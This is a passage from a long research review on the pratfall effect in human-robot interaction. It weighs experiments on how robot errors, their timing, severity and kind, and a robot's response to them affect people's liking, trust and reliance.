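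People were more often amused by the swearing and the insults than by the cheating, which more often left them angry, confused or surprised. They also rated the cheating robot less fair and less honest. One participant wrote that its conduct was "made all the more galling by his unreadable expression and smug attitude." The cheating robot was the only one that people described as an agent significantly more often than the robot that stretched. So cheating made the robot seem most like a person, but people found other misbehaviour funnier. This suggests that amusement explains any gain in liking better than humanising does, but it is only indirect evidence because Yasuda and colleagues did not report how much people liked the robot.

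An earlier experiment by Litoiu and colleagues counts against novelty as a complete explanation. A robot playing rock-paper-scissors sometimes changed its hand gesture after playing, in order to win, lose or tie. People were more likely to see it as an agent when it cheated to win. All the changes were equally unusual for a robot, so people were responding to the result of the cheating as well as to its strangeness.

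The activity account explains some results better. A faultless robot can be tedious, and Hart reports that people who played 20 fair rounds against Nico were bored. Biswas and Murray's joking version of MARC did better than the plain one without making more mistakes, so livelier behaviour alone can raise a robot's ratings. In Salem and colleagues' experiment, likeability rose by 0.23 points when the robot added matching gestures and by another 0.44 when some of the gestures were wrong. Taken at face value, movement accounted for about a third of the total gain and the mistakes for the rest, but neither increase was statistically significant.

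The NAO's silences are also hard to explain with the activity account. People reacted about as often when the robot said nothing for 15 seconds during the interview as when it repeated a sentence six times. A silent robot is doing less than usual, so the account fits only if the silence itself counts as a novel event. But then the account covers any error that people notice and no longer makes a separate prediction.

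Amusement usually fades when a joke is repeated. Yasuda and colleagues found that the emotional response to a robot's swearing and insults differed less from the control the second time. They suggested that exact repetition may have made the robot's words sound less novel and more robotic. The NAO in the 2017 experiment made eight errors, most of them different, which may have helped keep them funny.

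The seriousness of an error should also matter, since people are unlikely to enjoy a joke that leaves them worse off. Kim and colleagues similarly predict that, in their planned experiment, a funny apology will restore more trust than an ordinary one after a minor error, but will lose that advantage or even backfire after a serious one. What people find funny may also depend on their culture. *Oh F\*\*k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* cites evidence that people find a swearing robot more humorous than offensive, at least in the United States.

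### Reassurance and expectations

In an interview with Digital Trends, Mirnig suggested instead that a robot's mistakes make people feel "closer and less inferior to technology." If so, people who meet a faulty robot should find robots less threatening afterwards. One participant in the 2017 experiment said that a flawless interaction would have been scary, but there was no sign in the questionnaires that the mistakes reassured people in general.

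The two groups' attitudes to robots did not differ significantly after the session. However, the published test statistics imply that people who had met the faulty robot were slightly more negative on all three scales, which covered interaction with robots, emotions in dealing with them and their influence on society. The difference was closest to significance on the social influence scale (p = 0.098). This is weak evidence against the reassurance account, because Mirnig and colleagues did not report whether the groups already differed beforehand. To make the scale more reliable, they also left out a statement about robots dominating society in the future, which was perhaps the item closest to the fear that a clumsy robot might relieve.

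*Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) reports another small test, in which people worked with a robot called Baxter on a manufacturing task. They rated the robot before and after, and likeability did not change significantly whether or not the robot was faulty. Perceived safety fell somewhat among people who had the faulty robot, which again is the opposite of reassurance, but the change was not significant. The reported statistics imply that only 18 people took part, so the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

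NTNU, a Norwegian university, reports that people who played a physical game with a robot found it especially satisfying when the robot missed. They may have enjoyed the miss because it helped them win, in which case they would probably have enjoyed it just as much with a human opponent. To show that a robot's mistakes reassure people, researchers would need to find that those who were nervous about robots beforehand gained most from seeing one fail. Mirnig and colleagues collected the necessary ratings but did not report this comparison.

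The expectation account starts from the claim that people think robots are perfect because films show them that way. At the start of the 2017 session, before anything had gone wrong, the NAO asked people for three properties they associated with robots. Only one person said robots often make errors, and only three called them precise or reliable, so most had not mentioned the subject. Mirnig and colleagues still took the answers as confirmation that people assume robots work perfectly. When the robot later asked what skills people would like a robot to have, eight mentioned reliability or doing as it was told, but this may have been more of a wish than an expectation. At the end, one person said the mistakes were just what one would expect from technology.

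Even if people expect robots to be perfect, that does not explain why a mistake would please them. Disappointed expectations can just as easily lower people's opinion of a robot, which may be part of what happened when the robot in the survey by Lee and colleagues brought the wrong drink. A mistake might surprise people who expected perfection, but they would like the robot more only if the surprise was funny, reassuring or humanising.

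Researchers could measure expectations by asking people beforehand how often they think the robot will fail. They could also change them by showing some participants a film of a perfect robot and others a film of a clumsy one. If the expectation account is right, the same stutter should raise liking more in people who have just watched the perfect robot. No robot study appears to have tested this.

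An experiment with four robots could separate the remaining accounts. One robot would work perfectly, another would stutter, a third would tell a short joke at the same points, and the last would do something unexpected but harmless. Researchers would first check with a separate group of people that the joke was as funny as the stutter, and the harmless act as surprising. If the joking robot gained as much liking as the stuttering one, amusement would be a sufficient explanation. If the unexpected act raised liking as much without making anyone laugh, activity would be the better explanation. If only the stutter raised liking, the researchers would still need ratings of human-likeness and unease to choose between humanising and reassurance.

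## Which mistakes are forgiven

Experiments that found people like faulty robots more mostly used different mistakes from those that found the opposite. People liked a NAO robot more when it stuttered and fell silent, but enjoyed a robot arm less when it brought the wrong cubes. Both findings could be right if people forgive some mistakes and not others.

To test this for liking, researchers would have to compare a faulty robot with a faultless one under at least two conditions, such as low and high stakes, and see whether the fault's effect changes. Hardly any experiments do this. The table separates what researchers have varied within one experiment from what readers can only infer by comparing experiments, which also differ in their robots, participants and questionnaires.

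| Condition | Varied within one experiment | Only inferred by comparing experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Whether a failure affected the participant personally | Harmless errors raise liking, while costly ones don't |
| Severity | Serious or trivial errors, with trust or warmth as the outcome | People stop liking a robot once its errors are serious |
| Timing | Early or late errors, with trust or familiarity as the outcome | An error raises liking only after the robot has proved itself |
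| Kind of failure | Clumsy, frozen or wrongly planned actions, mostly with trust or reliability as the outcome | Social errors harm liking more than errors in the task |
| Repetition | The same failure three times or three different ones | A mistake loses its charm when the robot repeats it |
| The robot's response | Silence, an exclamation, an apology or an explanation | Faulty robots owe their likeability to what they do after the error |

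### What the person stands to lose

In *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018) reviewed 52 studies of how people deal with robots that fail. Several, including the experiment by Mirnig and colleagues, had found that failures could be enjoyable. The reviewers warned that the errors in these studies were not critical and had little personal relevance for the participants. People may have enjoyed the NAO's stutter because it had no consequences for them.

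Their review is not always reliable on the likeability results. It lists the NAO experiment among studies in which failures made robots less likeable, but a few paragraphs later it correctly reports that people liked the faulty robot better.

The reviewers also compared two experiments on trust. In a 2015 experiment by Salem and colleagues, a home-care robot seemed less trustworthy when it was faulty. In the other experiment, people judged the factory robot Baxter much the same with or without faults. The home-care robot's failures could have had irreversible consequences, while Baxter's were subtle. But one robot was in a home and the other was doing a manufacturing task, so the setting could explain the difference just as well.

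Honig and Oron-Gilad later tested personal relevance directly, with Romi Gideoni, in *Is it personal*. They called a failure personally relevant if it affected someone's own goals or values, and they created some of these failures through damage to property. They expected personally relevant failures to reduce trust, likeability and willingness to use the robot more than impersonal ones would. As the laundry-sorting results showed, trust fell in two of the three experiments. The study is less useful for drawing conclusions about liking, because the researchers treated likeability and willingness to use the robot as one outcome, and someone can like a robot without wanting to use it.

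High stakes explain the loss of trust better than they explain the results for liking. The wrong drink in the survey by Lee and colleagues reduced trust but not liking, and the Honda robot got the best ratings despite making people worse at their task. But Chris, in the survey, was a character in a story, and the people unpacking kitchen items with the Honda robot were helping an imaginary friend. Neither study shows how people feel about a robot that breaks something of their own.

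### Serious errors and early errors

In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues varied how serious a robot's errors were in an online picture story. They analysed the answers of 154 people, who imagined living with Jace, a fictional humanoid robot that did ten household tasks. For one group, Jace did everything right. For the other four groups, it got the first three and last three tasks wrong. These groups saw serious errors both times, trivial errors both times, serious errors followed by trivial ones, or trivial errors followed by serious ones.

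Jace's serious errors included leaving the pet hamster outside in very cold weather and bringing a dishwasher tablet instead of paracetamol. The trivial ones included picking the wrong puzzle piece and changing the channel during a favourite show. The story ended with a kitchen fire. Participants could let Jace deal with it, fight it together with Jace, fight it alone, or leave with Jace and call the fire brigade.

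People who had seen no errors were more likely to leave the fire to Jace than would be expected if errors had no effect, and people who had seen serious errors at both the start and the end were more likely to reject its help. The other three groups did not differ significantly from what would be expected. This is good evidence that repeated serious errors reduce trust, though the result is unsurprising for a robot that confuses detergent with medicine.

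The experiment did not measure whether people liked Jace less because of its errors. The closest evidence comes from the escape-room study by van Waveren and colleagues, in which a more severe failure did not make the robot seem significantly less warm than a milder one. So people might still like a robot after a serious error, even if they would not trust it to deal with a fire.

Rossi and colleagues also concluded that errors do more damage at the start of a relationship. They based this mainly on six people who each visited a house with a real robot, Care-O-bot 4, six times over three weeks. The robot made serious errors on the first day for three of them and on the last day for the other three. For example, it revealed their personal information to a visitor, and a researcher rushed in to say it had left the gas on.

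When an alarm then signalled a pretend fire in the garage, two of the three people who had just seen the errors trusted the robot to handle the fire, and the third chose to work with the robot. None of the three who had seen the errors on the first day trusted it. With two groups of three, even a perfect split would arise by chance one time in ten. The online experiment had far more people and included two groups that differed only in whether the serious errors came first or last, and neither group stood out.

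When Care-O-bot asked participants whether it had made any errors, they said it had not, but they later rated its errors as serious. Rossi and colleagues suggested that people had been reluctant to criticise the robot in its presence. Researchers who collect ratings in front of the robot could therefore mistake politeness for forgiveness.

*A Robot's Slip of the Tongue* (Gompei and Umemuro, 2015) studied the timing of a much milder error. Mirnig and colleagues described the slips as coming early or late in a conversation, but Honig and Oron-Gilad, in their review, describe them as coming on different days. According to the review, speech errors on the first day did not change how familiar the robot seemed, but the robot seemed moderately more familiar when it made its first error on the second day.

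This result is close to the original idea of the pratfall effect, because the robot had a day to show that it could speak properly before it slipped. The NAO tested by Mirnig and colleagues also worked normally for the first few questions and tasks. But familiarity is not the same as likeability, and other studies in the review found different effects of timing. Lucas and colleagues found that errors later in a conversation, especially after a period of good performance, made a robot less persuasive. Desai and colleagues found in a preliminary study that failures in the middle or at the end did more harm to trust, but in a later experiment early unreliability did more harm. There is no consistent rule about timing, and its effect may depend on what people are judging.

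### Slips, lapses and planning mistakes

The psychologist James Reason sorted human errors by where they arise, and robot researchers have borrowed his categories. A slip is a correct plan carried out badly, as when a robot reaches for a bottle but pushes it away. In a lapse, the plan is correct but is lost partway through, so the robot may stop and make no progress. The third category is a wrong plan carried out properly, such as neatly throwing away the wrong object. Reason called this a "mistake", but "planning mistake" is clearer because people ordinarily call all three mistakes.

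*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (March 2026) compared mistakes by having people bet money on a robot. Each participant began with $10. Before each video, they staked $2 either on a robot arm putting a plastic bottle in the bin or on a coin toss. If they bet on the robot and it failed, they lost the $2. Someone who chooses the robot presumably thinks it has at least an even chance of succeeding, so the choice shows what people expect without asking them to rate the robot.

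Participants also rated their confidence in each bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted confidence in the robot as positive and confidence in the coin as negative, which gave a scale from −5 to 5. A person who switched from betting on the robot with a confidence of 3 to betting on the coin with a confidence of 2 moved down five points.

After the first bet, each person watched one of 11 videos and then bet again. In five videos the robot failed, and in another five it failed in the same way but then put the bottle in the bin. In the last, it succeeded straight away. The table shows the average change between the two bets.

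| What the robot did | Kind of failure | Change after the failure alone | Change when success followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | Slip | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | Lapse | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | Planning mistake | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Threw away a stapler | Planning mistake | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos flask | Planning mistake | +0.19 | +1.93 |
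| Put the bottle in the bin straight away | None | – | +1.31 |

On average, people lost the most confidence after the slip and the least after the planning mistakes, possibly because a robot that drops a stapler neatly into the bin has shown that it can pick things up. One participant who saw this wrote that the robot was capable, but was unsure whether it would choose the right item next time.

The ranking is uncertain. Each video had only about 30 viewers, and the test for a difference among the five failures gave p = 0.034. When the researchers corrected for the three main tests they had planned, this rose to 0.068, above their threshold of 0.05. The thermos video may also make planning mistakes look more forgivable than they are, because 42 per cent of its viewers thought the robot had succeeded. The researchers added the stapler and the pen after they discovered this. The slip lowered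 the score by 1.72 points more than the pen did, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so chance could easily account for it.

The benefit of a later success is much clearer. Confidence rose after every video that ended with the bottle in the bin, and fell by an average of 1.64 points after those that did not (p < 0.001 for the difference). Among the videos that ended in success, the researchers detected no effect of the earlier failure, though they could have missed a modest one. After everyone had watched two more successes, 95 per cent bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. People who had first seen a failure with no recovery were still slightly less confident, at 3.88 against 4.58 for the rest.

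All this concerns reliability, and liking may follow a different pattern. The NAO's failed grasp was a slip, and TIAGo made roughly the same kind of error when it knocked parts off the table in Bristol. People liked both robots more than their faultless versions. TIAGo's wrong instruction was closer to a planning mistake and made no significant difference to liking. Slips may therefore reduce people's confidence in a robot the most and also endear it to them the most. That is a guess from separate experiments, and a study could test it by adding a likeability scale to the bets.

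### The same failure again

Freezing did much less harm in another 2026 experiment. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had people work with a TIAGo robot on six tangrams, puzzles in which seven flat pieces form a picture. The robot placed four pieces of each puzzle and the participant placed three. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot failed in one of three ways:

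- It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, then carried on.
- It put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged.
- It failed to grip a piece but went through the motions of placing it.

Of the 54 participants, 36 saw all three failures, and they judged freezing significantly less severe than the other two. In the betting study, freezing had been the second most damaging failure. The results probably differ because the arm in the video gave up and left the bottle on the table, whereas TIAGo finished placing its piece after freezing. One participant said TIAGo "just needed more time". This fits the finding from the bets that people overlook a failure if the robot then succeeds.

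The misplaced triangle, a planning mistake, did more harm here than similar errors did in the videos. Unlike people who only watch a robot throw away a stapler, participants were left with a mistake to fix, and it made one of them doubt their own reading of the puzzle.

The other 18 participants saw the same failure three times, so the researchers could test whether people forgive a repeated fault more readily than a series of different ones. Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, in which nothing went wrong, and 5.69 after the first failure. It did not fall significantly further with later failures. After the second failure, people who had seen two different faults rated the robot as less intelligent than those who had seen the same fault twice. After the third, the two groups' ratings no longer differed significantly (p = 0.84).

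Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that a repeated fault looks like one broken part, while varied faults make the whole machine seem unreliable. The explanation makes sense, but it rests on a single comparison that only just reached significance (z = −1.97, against a threshold of −1.96). Their abstract reports smaller losses of both trust and perceived intelligence when the failures were alike, yet trust did not differ significantly between the groups at any point.

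They also argue that a severe failure shocks people more when it follows a mild one. Trust did depend on how severe the previous failure had been, but the test of whether a mild failure made the next severe one worse was not significant (p = 0.19).

Other studies suggest that people can get used to a robot's faults. Alzahrani and colleagues found that trust in a NAO robot grew over several sessions even though its error rate stayed the same. In a study by Benford and colleagues, professional dancers slowly came to trust an unpredictable robot as they learned to anticipate its movements. A predictable fault is easier to work around, which is a good reason to trust the robot more, but the fault may not stay funny. None of these results shows how much people like a robot after it has repeated the same fault many times.

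### Bad manners and bad work

The failures in the betting and tangram experiments all concerned the task. In *Social Errors in Human-Robot Interaction*, Tian and Oviatt call these performance errors, which make a robot seem less intelligent or less able to do its job, such as failing to register a spoken command in a noisy room. Social errors, such as interrupting someone at a bad moment, break social norms and damage people's view of the robot's social skills and their relationship with it.

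Tian and Oviatt's division resembles the one between technical failures and social norm violations, but they sort errors by their effect on people instead of by their cause. A slow processor is a technical problem, but it can produce a social error if the robot's delayed reply seems rude. One event can also be both kinds of error, as when a robot repeatedly fails to register a command and the user gives up in irritation.

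Defining a social error as one that damages the relationship between a person and a robot makes the pratfall effect harder to study, because an interruption that made people like the robot more would not count as a social error. To find out which errors people forgive, researchers need to define errors by what the robot does and then measure how people respond.

The likeability experiments have not separated social norm violations from technical failures well. Mirnig and colleagues gave every participant in the faulty group four of each, so their likeability score reflects the mixture. Topoglu and colleagues had Pepper commit only social violations, but they measured trust and rapport rather than likeability. Garcia and colleagues, cited by Tabatabaei and colleagues, compared different errors made by a moving robot and found that trust fell more when it invaded people's personal space than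 when it stopped abruptly or turned corners badly. This suggests that bad manners can reduce trust more than clumsy driving does. However, a robot that comes too close may also frighten people, so the loss of trust may be partly due to fear rather than rudeness.

### What the robot does next

A robot's response to its own mistake can affect people as much as the mistake does. If a robot drops a cup and says "Oops", people might rate it higher because they like its clumsiness or because the remark amuses them. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the mistake the same and changing only the response.

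*Oh F\*\*k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* reports three experiments. In the first two, 76 students and then 98 other adults in the United States watched videos of a wheeled robot bumping into a table, knocking over a cup and dropping a pen. The researchers used the same footage of each accident but varied whether the robot said nothing, made a mild exclamation such as "Oops", or swore.

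Both groups found the robot most likeable when it made the mild exclamation. The students also preferred the swearing robot to the silent one, while the other adults rated those two about the same. Ratings were particularly low for one oath with a religious meaning. When the researchers left out the videos of the error where the robot used it, the students no longer rated the mild robot as significantly more likeable than the swearing one. In both experiments, the robot also seemed warmer and more competent when it spoke than when it stayed silent after the same mistake.

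In the third experiment, the robot bumped into a table while handing out gift bags in a university library. Three of 18 people laughed at its reaction when it stayed silent, compared with 12 of 17 when it said "oops" and 13 of 17 when it swore. Most of the laughter therefore depended on the remark, though the remark also drew attention to the mistake, which four people in the silent group had not noticed. Despite the extra laughter, ratings of friendliness did not differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.243), although the groups were too small to rule out a difference.

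In all three experiments, every robot made a mistake. The results therefore show that it helps for a robot to say something after a blunder, but not that a blunder followed by "Oops" is better than no blunder. The paper also cites *Who's Laughing NAO?*, in which Green and colleagues (2022) found that people forgave a robot more easily when it used affirming humour to acknowledge a mistake, which is also a benefit of the joke rather than the mistake.

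*The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust in social robots* (Cameron and colleagues, 2021) studied a mobile guide robot that made an error. People found the robot more likeable when it only apologised, but more capable when it identified the error and said how it would put things right.

The tangram experiment also varied the robot's response to a failure. The robot either ignored the failure, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the participant to fix it if necessary, or explained the failure, apologised and corrected any problem that could be corrected. After a failed grip or a misplaced piece, people trusted the robot more if it acknowledged the failure in either way, and the full explanation was not significantly better than the vague one. After a freeze, acknowledgement made no significant difference. Tabatabaei and colleagues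 suggest that people may accept a short pause as normal until the robot calls it a fault.

One participant described the robot's reaction to its failure as "very charming" because it admitted the mistake and said it would try again. In a study with only one overall rating at the end, this liking for the admission could have appeared as a liking for faulty robots.

A robot can respond to failure with movement as well as words. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements for a robot that cannot finish a task, such as lifting a cup that is too heavy. The gripper stays on the cup while the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the movement it would have made, so the elbow rises as if straining to lift. The software balances how closely these parts follow the gripper's intended direction against how smooth the motion is. The robot makes the attempt quickly,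 returns more slowly and repeats the sequence twice.

The researchers showed 120 people videos of five impossible tasks, which also included opening a locked cabinet and pushing a shelf that would not move. For comparison, another version of the robot repeated its approach to the object and stopped. Among people who saw the straining movement, 95 per cent picked the correct goal as their first choice, compared with 60 per cent of those who saw the repeated failure. Participants then watched both versions and rated the one that strained as more trustworthy and a better teammate. They were also more willing to help it and to work with it again.

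Kwon and colleagues mention the pratfall effect as a reason showing a limitation might make a robot more likeable, but they did not measure likeability or include a robot that succeeded. Both versions failed to lift the cup, so the higher ratings came from showing what the robot was trying to do. Seeing the two side by side probably also made the difference more obvious than it would be to someone with only one robot.

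The survey by Lee and colleagues comes closer to the missing comparison because it included both a robot that apologised for its mistake and one that brought the right drink. The robot that apologised was liked more on average, but only that robot said anything considerate. A fairer test would give the correct robot an equally kind or funny line. If people then liked the two robots equally, a designer could use the line without the mistake.

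## Liking a robot and approving of what it did

People can think a mistake was bad and still like the robot that made it. In most experiments on likeability, participants rated the whole robot once, at the end of a session, so the ratings can't show how they judged the mistake itself. A few studies measured several things at once, and the results for different measures often conflicted.

### A more enjoyable opponent

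In *Errare humanum est* (Ragni, Rudenko and colleagues, 2016), people competed against a robot in a reasoning task and a memory task. The robot either performed without errors or made occasional mistakes and seemed to have a limited memory. According to Mirnig and colleagues, participants rated the erring robot as less competent, reliable and intelligent than the faultless one, but enjoyed the interaction more. Correia, Guerra and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploring the Impact of Fault Justification in Human-Robot Trust* that participants also found the erring robot easier to interact with.

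Both results could have the same cause, because an opponent who makes mistakes is easier to beat. The experiment therefore shows that people can enjoy an interaction with a robot they think is less capable, but not that they would enjoy the same mistakes from a robot working for them. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, enjoyment, satisfaction and trust all fell when a robot arm brought the wrong cubes.

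Participants also did worse at the tasks when their robot opponent made mistakes. Ragni and colleagues suggested that people had adjusted their own performance to match the robot's. If so, a robot that forgot things while playing memory games with older people could be more fun but give them less practice, and a designer who measured only enjoyment would still choose it.

Both summaries of the experiment give the direction of these differences but not their size, so they don't show whether the gain in enjoyment was larger or smaller than the loss of respect.

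### Four separate judgements

Research on faulty robots often treats four things as if they were one.

| Judgement | What it concerns | Example of a question or test |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | The robot as a whole | How friendly is the robot? |
| Enjoyment | The time spent with it | How much fun was the game? |
| Approval | One particular action | Should the robot do that again? |
| Reliance | What the person does later | Does the person follow the robot's directions? |

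The visitor whose robot let go of a pen too early may like the robot and enjoy the laugh, but still think it should have held on longer. The next time the robot offers a pen, the visitor may put a hand underneath in case it falls.

The table omits ratings of competence and trust because they are beliefs about what a robot can do, not judgements of a particular action. These beliefs often affect whether people rely on a robot, but someone may think a robot is generally competent and still think it did something stupid.

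There is much less evidence about approval than about the other three judgements, because researchers have rarely asked people what they thought of a single action by a robot.

### Following a robot that people don't trust

People can also trust a robot less without relying on it less. In the 2015 experiment by Salem and colleagues, a robot behaved either correctly or faultily at the start, then made odd requests, including throwing away a letter, pouring orange juice and disclosing information. Correia and colleagues report that people found the faulty robot less reliable, less trustworthy and less human-like, but were about as willing to do what it asked.

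Robinette and colleagues found something similar in 2014 with a simulated robot that guided people out of danger. According to Mirnig and colleagues, people's attitudes to the robot became significantly worse after its first error, but this did not affect whether they followed it the next time. Correia and colleagues cite work by Robinette's team in which people tended to trust a robot too much during an emergency evacuation, whether or not it had made errors beforehand.

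People may follow a robot they distrust for several reasons. Someone trying to leave a dangerous building may have no better guide, and a volunteer in an experiment may assume that the researchers want them to cooperate. Almost everyone obeyed the NAO that told them to throw blocks on the floor, but this is little evidence that they thought the order was sensible. Researchers therefore can't assume that people who comply with a robot's request approve of it.

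Errors sometimes reduce reliance. Pepper had less influence on people's decisions once it began to interrupt and argue badly, and people who had read about repeated serious errors by the fictional robot Jace were more likely to reject its help with a fire. In both cases, participants had an easy alternative to relying on the robot, because they could keep their own answer or deal with the fire themselves. This may explain why the results differ from those of the evacuation studies, but nobody appears to have tested it by varying the alternatives within one experiment.

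Correia and colleagues also ran their own experiment, using a fault similar to one that people had reacted well to in 2017. Participants took turns with a NAO robot to complete tangram puzzles on a touchscreen. In the middle of the third puzzle, the robot began to announce its turn, got stuck on the word "my" and froze for 50 seconds. The game then either continued or restarted. The robot either blamed the freeze on a failure in its speech module or did not mention it. A separate group played with a robot that did not fail.

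In the tangram experiment, people trusted the faulty robot less than the one that worked. An explanation reduced the loss of trust, but only when the game could continue from where it had stopped. The NAO that people liked more in the 2017 experiment had also got stuck on a word, so the same kind of stutter may make a robot more likeable and less trusted. However, the tangram robot was a partner in a shared task, and it froze for longer than the NAO, whose longest silences lasted 15 seconds. Researchers would need to measure liking and trust in the same people to show the effect directly.

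### How manners affect people's judgement

The four judgements are separate, but they can influence one another. The halo effect is the tendency to rate someone's other qualities more highly because of one good quality. If this happens with robots, people who like a robot may judge its failures more generously.

In *Impact of politeness and performance quality of android robots*, Saeki and Ueda (2024) asked 80 people in Japan to read 32 short scenarios in which either a human or an android (a robot that looks like a person) helped them. In the service scenarios, the helper gave directions in a department store or explained how to fill in a form for sending a parcel. In the expert scenarios, it gave directions in a hospital or explained how to treat back pain. The helper was either polite or casual, and its help either worked or left the person with a minor problem to sort out.

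Participants rated how much they liked the helper, whether they would like to interact with it again, and how much it had helped them accomplish the task. The table shows the average ratings, out of 7, for androids whose help did not work.

| Scenario | Android's manner | Liking | Wish to interact again | Help with the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Polite | 4.01 | 3.35 | 2.90 |
| Service | Casual | 3.30 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
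| Expert | Polite | 4.15 | 3.70 | 3.51 |
| Expert | Casual | 3.70 | 3.31 | 3.49 |

In the service scenarios, people gave the polite android more credit for helping, even though its advice had also failed. The difference was 0.31 points, a little under half the difference in liking. In the expert scenarios, people also liked the polite android more, but gave it almost no extra credit for helping. People may see good manners as part of the help they get at a reception desk, but someone with a bad back mainly wants exercises that work.

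Whether the help worked mattered far more than politeness. The polite service android's rating for help was 6.59 when it succeeded and 3.69 points lower when it failed, a difference about 12 times the effect of politeness on the same rating. Failure lowered liking for the polite android by 1.91 points, less than three times the effect of politeness. People's ratings of help therefore depended mostly on the result, while the android's manner had a much larger relative influence on how much they liked it. Researchers who want to know whether a robot did its job should ask people to rate its help, not just how much they liked it.

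The effect of a robot's manners on how much people think it helped may also be less robust than this experiment suggests. Saeki and Ueda (2024), in *Sequential model based on human cognitive processing to robot acceptance*, used the department-store directions again with pictures of 12 robots that people had found more or less appealing, and analysed answers from 76 participants. After a minor failure, people were more willing to interact again with a robot that was polite or looked appealing. Neither quality significantly changed how much they thought it had helped.

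People's wish to interact with a robot again was still closely related to how much credit they gave it for helping, with a correlation of 0.72 after a failure and 0.48 after a success. Those who felt that a robot had helped them despite failing tended to want to use it again. This could be a halo effect, or a sensible judgment that a robot that was some help is worth using again.

In another experiment reported with the android study, Saeki and Ueda found that people were more willing to return to polite helpers because they thought these helpers would not fail the next time. Politeness is poor evidence of that, since a polite robot receptionist that has just sent a customer the wrong way is not obviously more likely to know the right way tomorrow. This seems a more serious problem than a few tenths of a point of extra credit, because it could lead people to rely on a robot that will fail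 them again. However, the participants only imagined their reactions, and they might be less forgiving if a robot actually sent them to the wrong end of a department store.

### The robot that asked for a job

A similar conflict between manner and performance arose with a physical robot. *Believing in BERT* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016) reports in full the BERT2 experiment that Robohub had described. The analysis covered 21 people, aged 22 to 72, who each made a pretend omelette with three versions of the robot. The robot handed them polystyrene eggs and salt, and afterwards they chose which version should get a job as a kitchen assistant.

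The first version worked silently and dropped nothing. The second was also silent, but dropped an egg and then tried a different way of handing eggs over. The third dropped an egg too, but it could speak and change its facial expression. It looked sad, apologised and warned the participant that it would try something different. Working with this version took about 50 per cent longer.

| Measure | Silent, no mistake | Silent, dropped an egg | Expressive, dropped an egg |
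|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.76 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.57 | 2.00 | 2.66 |
| Frustration (1–5) | 2.52 | 2.80 | 2.23 |
| People who gave it the job | 6 | 0 | 15 |

Among the silent robots, dropping the egg lowered trust by more than half a point (p = 0.002), and nobody gave the clumsy one the job. The expressive robot also dropped an egg, but its manner restored the lost trust. Hamacher and colleagues did not test an expressive robot that dropped nothing, which might have done better than all three.

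People's choices also differed from their satisfaction. Only one participant was more satisfied with the faultless silent robot than with the expressive one, but six gave the faultless robot the job. All six cited its reliability. Two of the people who chose the expressive robot said they would reconsider if the task were for work. These participants seem to have judged how the session felt separately from which robot they would want to depend on.

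Even judgements about time did not match how long the robots took. People felt less rushed by the expressive robot than by the faultless one, and three said the faultless robot had seemed slow. One participant had to say "yes" four times before the expressive robot released an egg, and looked distressed, but still chose that robot, explaining that being able to answer it made a big difference. So a person can dislike part of an interaction, such as a speech recognition failure, and still prefer the robot.

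At the end of the task, the expressive robot asked people whether it had done well and whether it had got the job. At least nine seemed unsure how to answer. One felt bad about saying no because the robot "was trying to do its job". Another wrote "emotional blackmail" on a notepad. A third person answered "maybe", which the robot could not understand, and then said yes, but later chose the faultless robot for the job on the questionnaire.

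Hamacher and colleagues concluded that people may lie to a robot to avoid hurting its feelings. The change of answer is one clear example, but the robot understood only "yes" and "no", so the participant's first, qualified answer was not an option. The incident doesn't cast much doubt on the 15 votes for the expressive robot, because people voted afterwards on a questionnaire, where they were free to contradict what they had told the robot.

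### Whether kindness distorts the ratings

If people soften their answers to spare a robot's feelings, high likeability scores for faulty robots could partly reflect politeness. Psychologists call the tendency to give socially acceptable answers instead of accurate ones social desirability bias. People who answered Care-O-bot with denials but later rated its errors as serious seem to have done the same thing.

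The best-known evidence that people extend this courtesy to machines comes from Nass and colleagues. People worked with a computer, then rated its performance on the same computer, on a different computer or on paper. They gave higher ratings when they answered on the computer they were rating. The differences were very large, between about one and two standard deviations, but each group had only ten people, and later tests with virtual characters, websites and smartphones did not find such a strong bias. An experiment with robots and 107 people also indicated that the effect was less robust than the original work implied.

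Having someone other than the robot collect the ratings is still sensible, since it takes little effort and avoids the problem. But general politeness could not explain why a faulty robot scores higher than a flawless one, because it would raise both scores. People would have to be especially kind to a robot that had failed. That is possible, given how participants responded to BERT2's sad face, but a stuttering NAO with a fixed face gave people less reason for pity.

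### Comforting a robot and correcting it

People help a failing robot as well as answering questions about it, and their help can show what they thought of its action. *Helping or watching it happen* (2026) examined this at Lund University in Sweden, where 17 people each played eight games of noughts and crosses against Epi, a humanoid robot that marked its squares with coloured balls. A hidden operator chose Epi's movements from a set of recordings. Epi had no sensors in its hands, so it sometimes missed or dropped a ball, then carried on and opened an empty hand over the board.

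The researchers analysed 26 short video clips, most of them showing these unplanned failures. One player made a sad face when Epi failed to pick up a ball. Another smiled or laughed awkwardly. A third kept leaning forward and back, apparently unsure whether to help or stay out of the robot's space, then pulled the ball from under its hand and put it in the right square. Some players tidied balls that Epi had knocked out of place, even when this made no difference to the game.

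A player may sympathise with the robot and still think it made a mistake. A sad face may mean that the player cares about the robot, or at least feels sorry for it, while moving the ball shows that the player thought the ball was in the wrong place. Within a few seconds, one player rolled a dropped ball towards its square while Epi's hand was still moving, then frowned and smiled. Someone who saw only the smile could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

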